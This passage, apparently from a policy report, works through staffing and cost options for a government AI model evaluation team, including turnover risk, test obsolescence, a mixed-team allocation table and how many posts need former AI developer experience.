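A laboratory or contractor has to replace its own leavers, so the government's main worry is losing the people who check the work. Suppose three of the five civil servants are the evaluator, security engineer and statistician who supervise a contractor. The chance that at least one of them leaves within a year is 39% if annual turnover is 15%, and 73% if it is 35%. Losing one would make it harder for the government to spot a bad test. Even experienced buyers find contractors hard to judge. Sponsors of six of the defence research centres told GAO that they struggled to measure the centres' effectiveness.

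### If half the tests become obsolete

IFP expects finished tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates. If so, a government can put many engineers on test design at first and move them to other work later. That plan would be risky if models improved quickly enough to make half the tests too easy within a year.

Assume the full set of tests takes 22 staff-years to build, which is two years' work for the 11 designers, and that a fifth of it needs replacing in a normal year. Replacement then takes 4.4 of the team's 11 staff-years and leaves 6.6 for new tests. If half the set became obsolete in one year, replacing it would take all 11 staff-years, and the team could not prepare for any new danger that year.

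The government could buy the missing 6.6 staff-years instead:

| Route | Cost of 6.6 extra staff-years | Could they help within the year? |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral hiring | $2.3–4.3 million | Partly, after three to six months of hiring |
| Academic assignments | $2.5–3.2 million | Partly, if universities release people |
| Trained career staff | $1.5–2.3 million | Unlikely |
| National laboratory | $2.3–4.1 million | Yes, for weapons tests |
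| Contracted evaluators | $2.8–4.8 million | Yes, with a standing contract |

Career staff are again the cheapest, but new recruits could not learn to design tests in time. This is the best argument for paying a contractor's higher rates for at least part of the work. Some old tests might need only a higher limit on how long an agent can work, which would require more computing but little design time.

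A career team with 35% turnover would struggle badly in such a year, because it would have 11 staff-years of redesign to do and fewer than ten designers with three years' experience.

### A mixed team

A government could combine the routes to avoid the worst weaknesses of each. In this example, career staff hold most permanent posts and outsiders fill the gaps. This allocation is a judgement based on what each route covers well.

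| Work | Posts | Who does it | Posts that seem to need developer experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations | 11 | 5 academics, 3 laboratory scientists, 3 career staff | 0 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 3 career staff, 2 contractors, 2 lateral hires | 2 |
| Running tests securely | 7 | 5 career staff, 2 laboratory staff | 0 |
| Reading safety documents | 4 | 2 academics, 2 career staff | 0 |
| Negotiating model access | 2 | 2 career staff | 0 |
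| Investigating incidents | 4 | 2 career staff, 1 contractor, 1 lateral hire | 1 |
| Management and briefings | 5 | 5 career staff | 0 |

This team has 22 career staff, seven academics, five people from a laboratory, three contractors and three lateral hires. It would cost $12.5 million to $18.3 million a year at the rates above. With a standing contract, it could run its first useful test in one or two months. It would probably need about two years to reach full strength, assuming the academics and laboratory scientists lead test design while the career staff learn.

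Three of the 40 posts still seem to need experience working at an AI developer. Two are in elicitation, where recent work on the strongest models helps a tester recognise when a poor score comes from a bad setup. These two people would take the hardest cases and teach their colleagues. The third would investigate incidents, which can raise questions about a developer's training runs that are hard to answer without having trained large models.

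One such person might know enough, but could leave or have to step aside when the programme tests a former employer's models. With annual turnover of 35%, a programme with one specialist has a 35% chance of losing that person within a year. A programme with three has about a 4% chance (0.35³) of losing them all, if they decide independently. Hiring the three from different developers would help, because a conflict of interest would then remove at most one of them from a case.

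The number of posts that need former developer staff depends mostly on how much of elicitation people can learn elsewhere. If only former developer staff could do it well, all seven elicitation posts would need them, and the investigator's post would bring the total to eight of the 40. If researchers could get the same experience by training large open-weight models on public supercomputers, the number might fall to zero. The American testing centre does not require developer experience even now. In its job notice for technical staff, NIST asks for a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, paid or unpaid, and does not specify the employer.

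Some of what these three people know will soon be out of date, so the government should plan to replace them every two or three years, which suits short tours of duty. That interval is an assumption about how fast the field moves. The two access negotiators would still need a law to back them.
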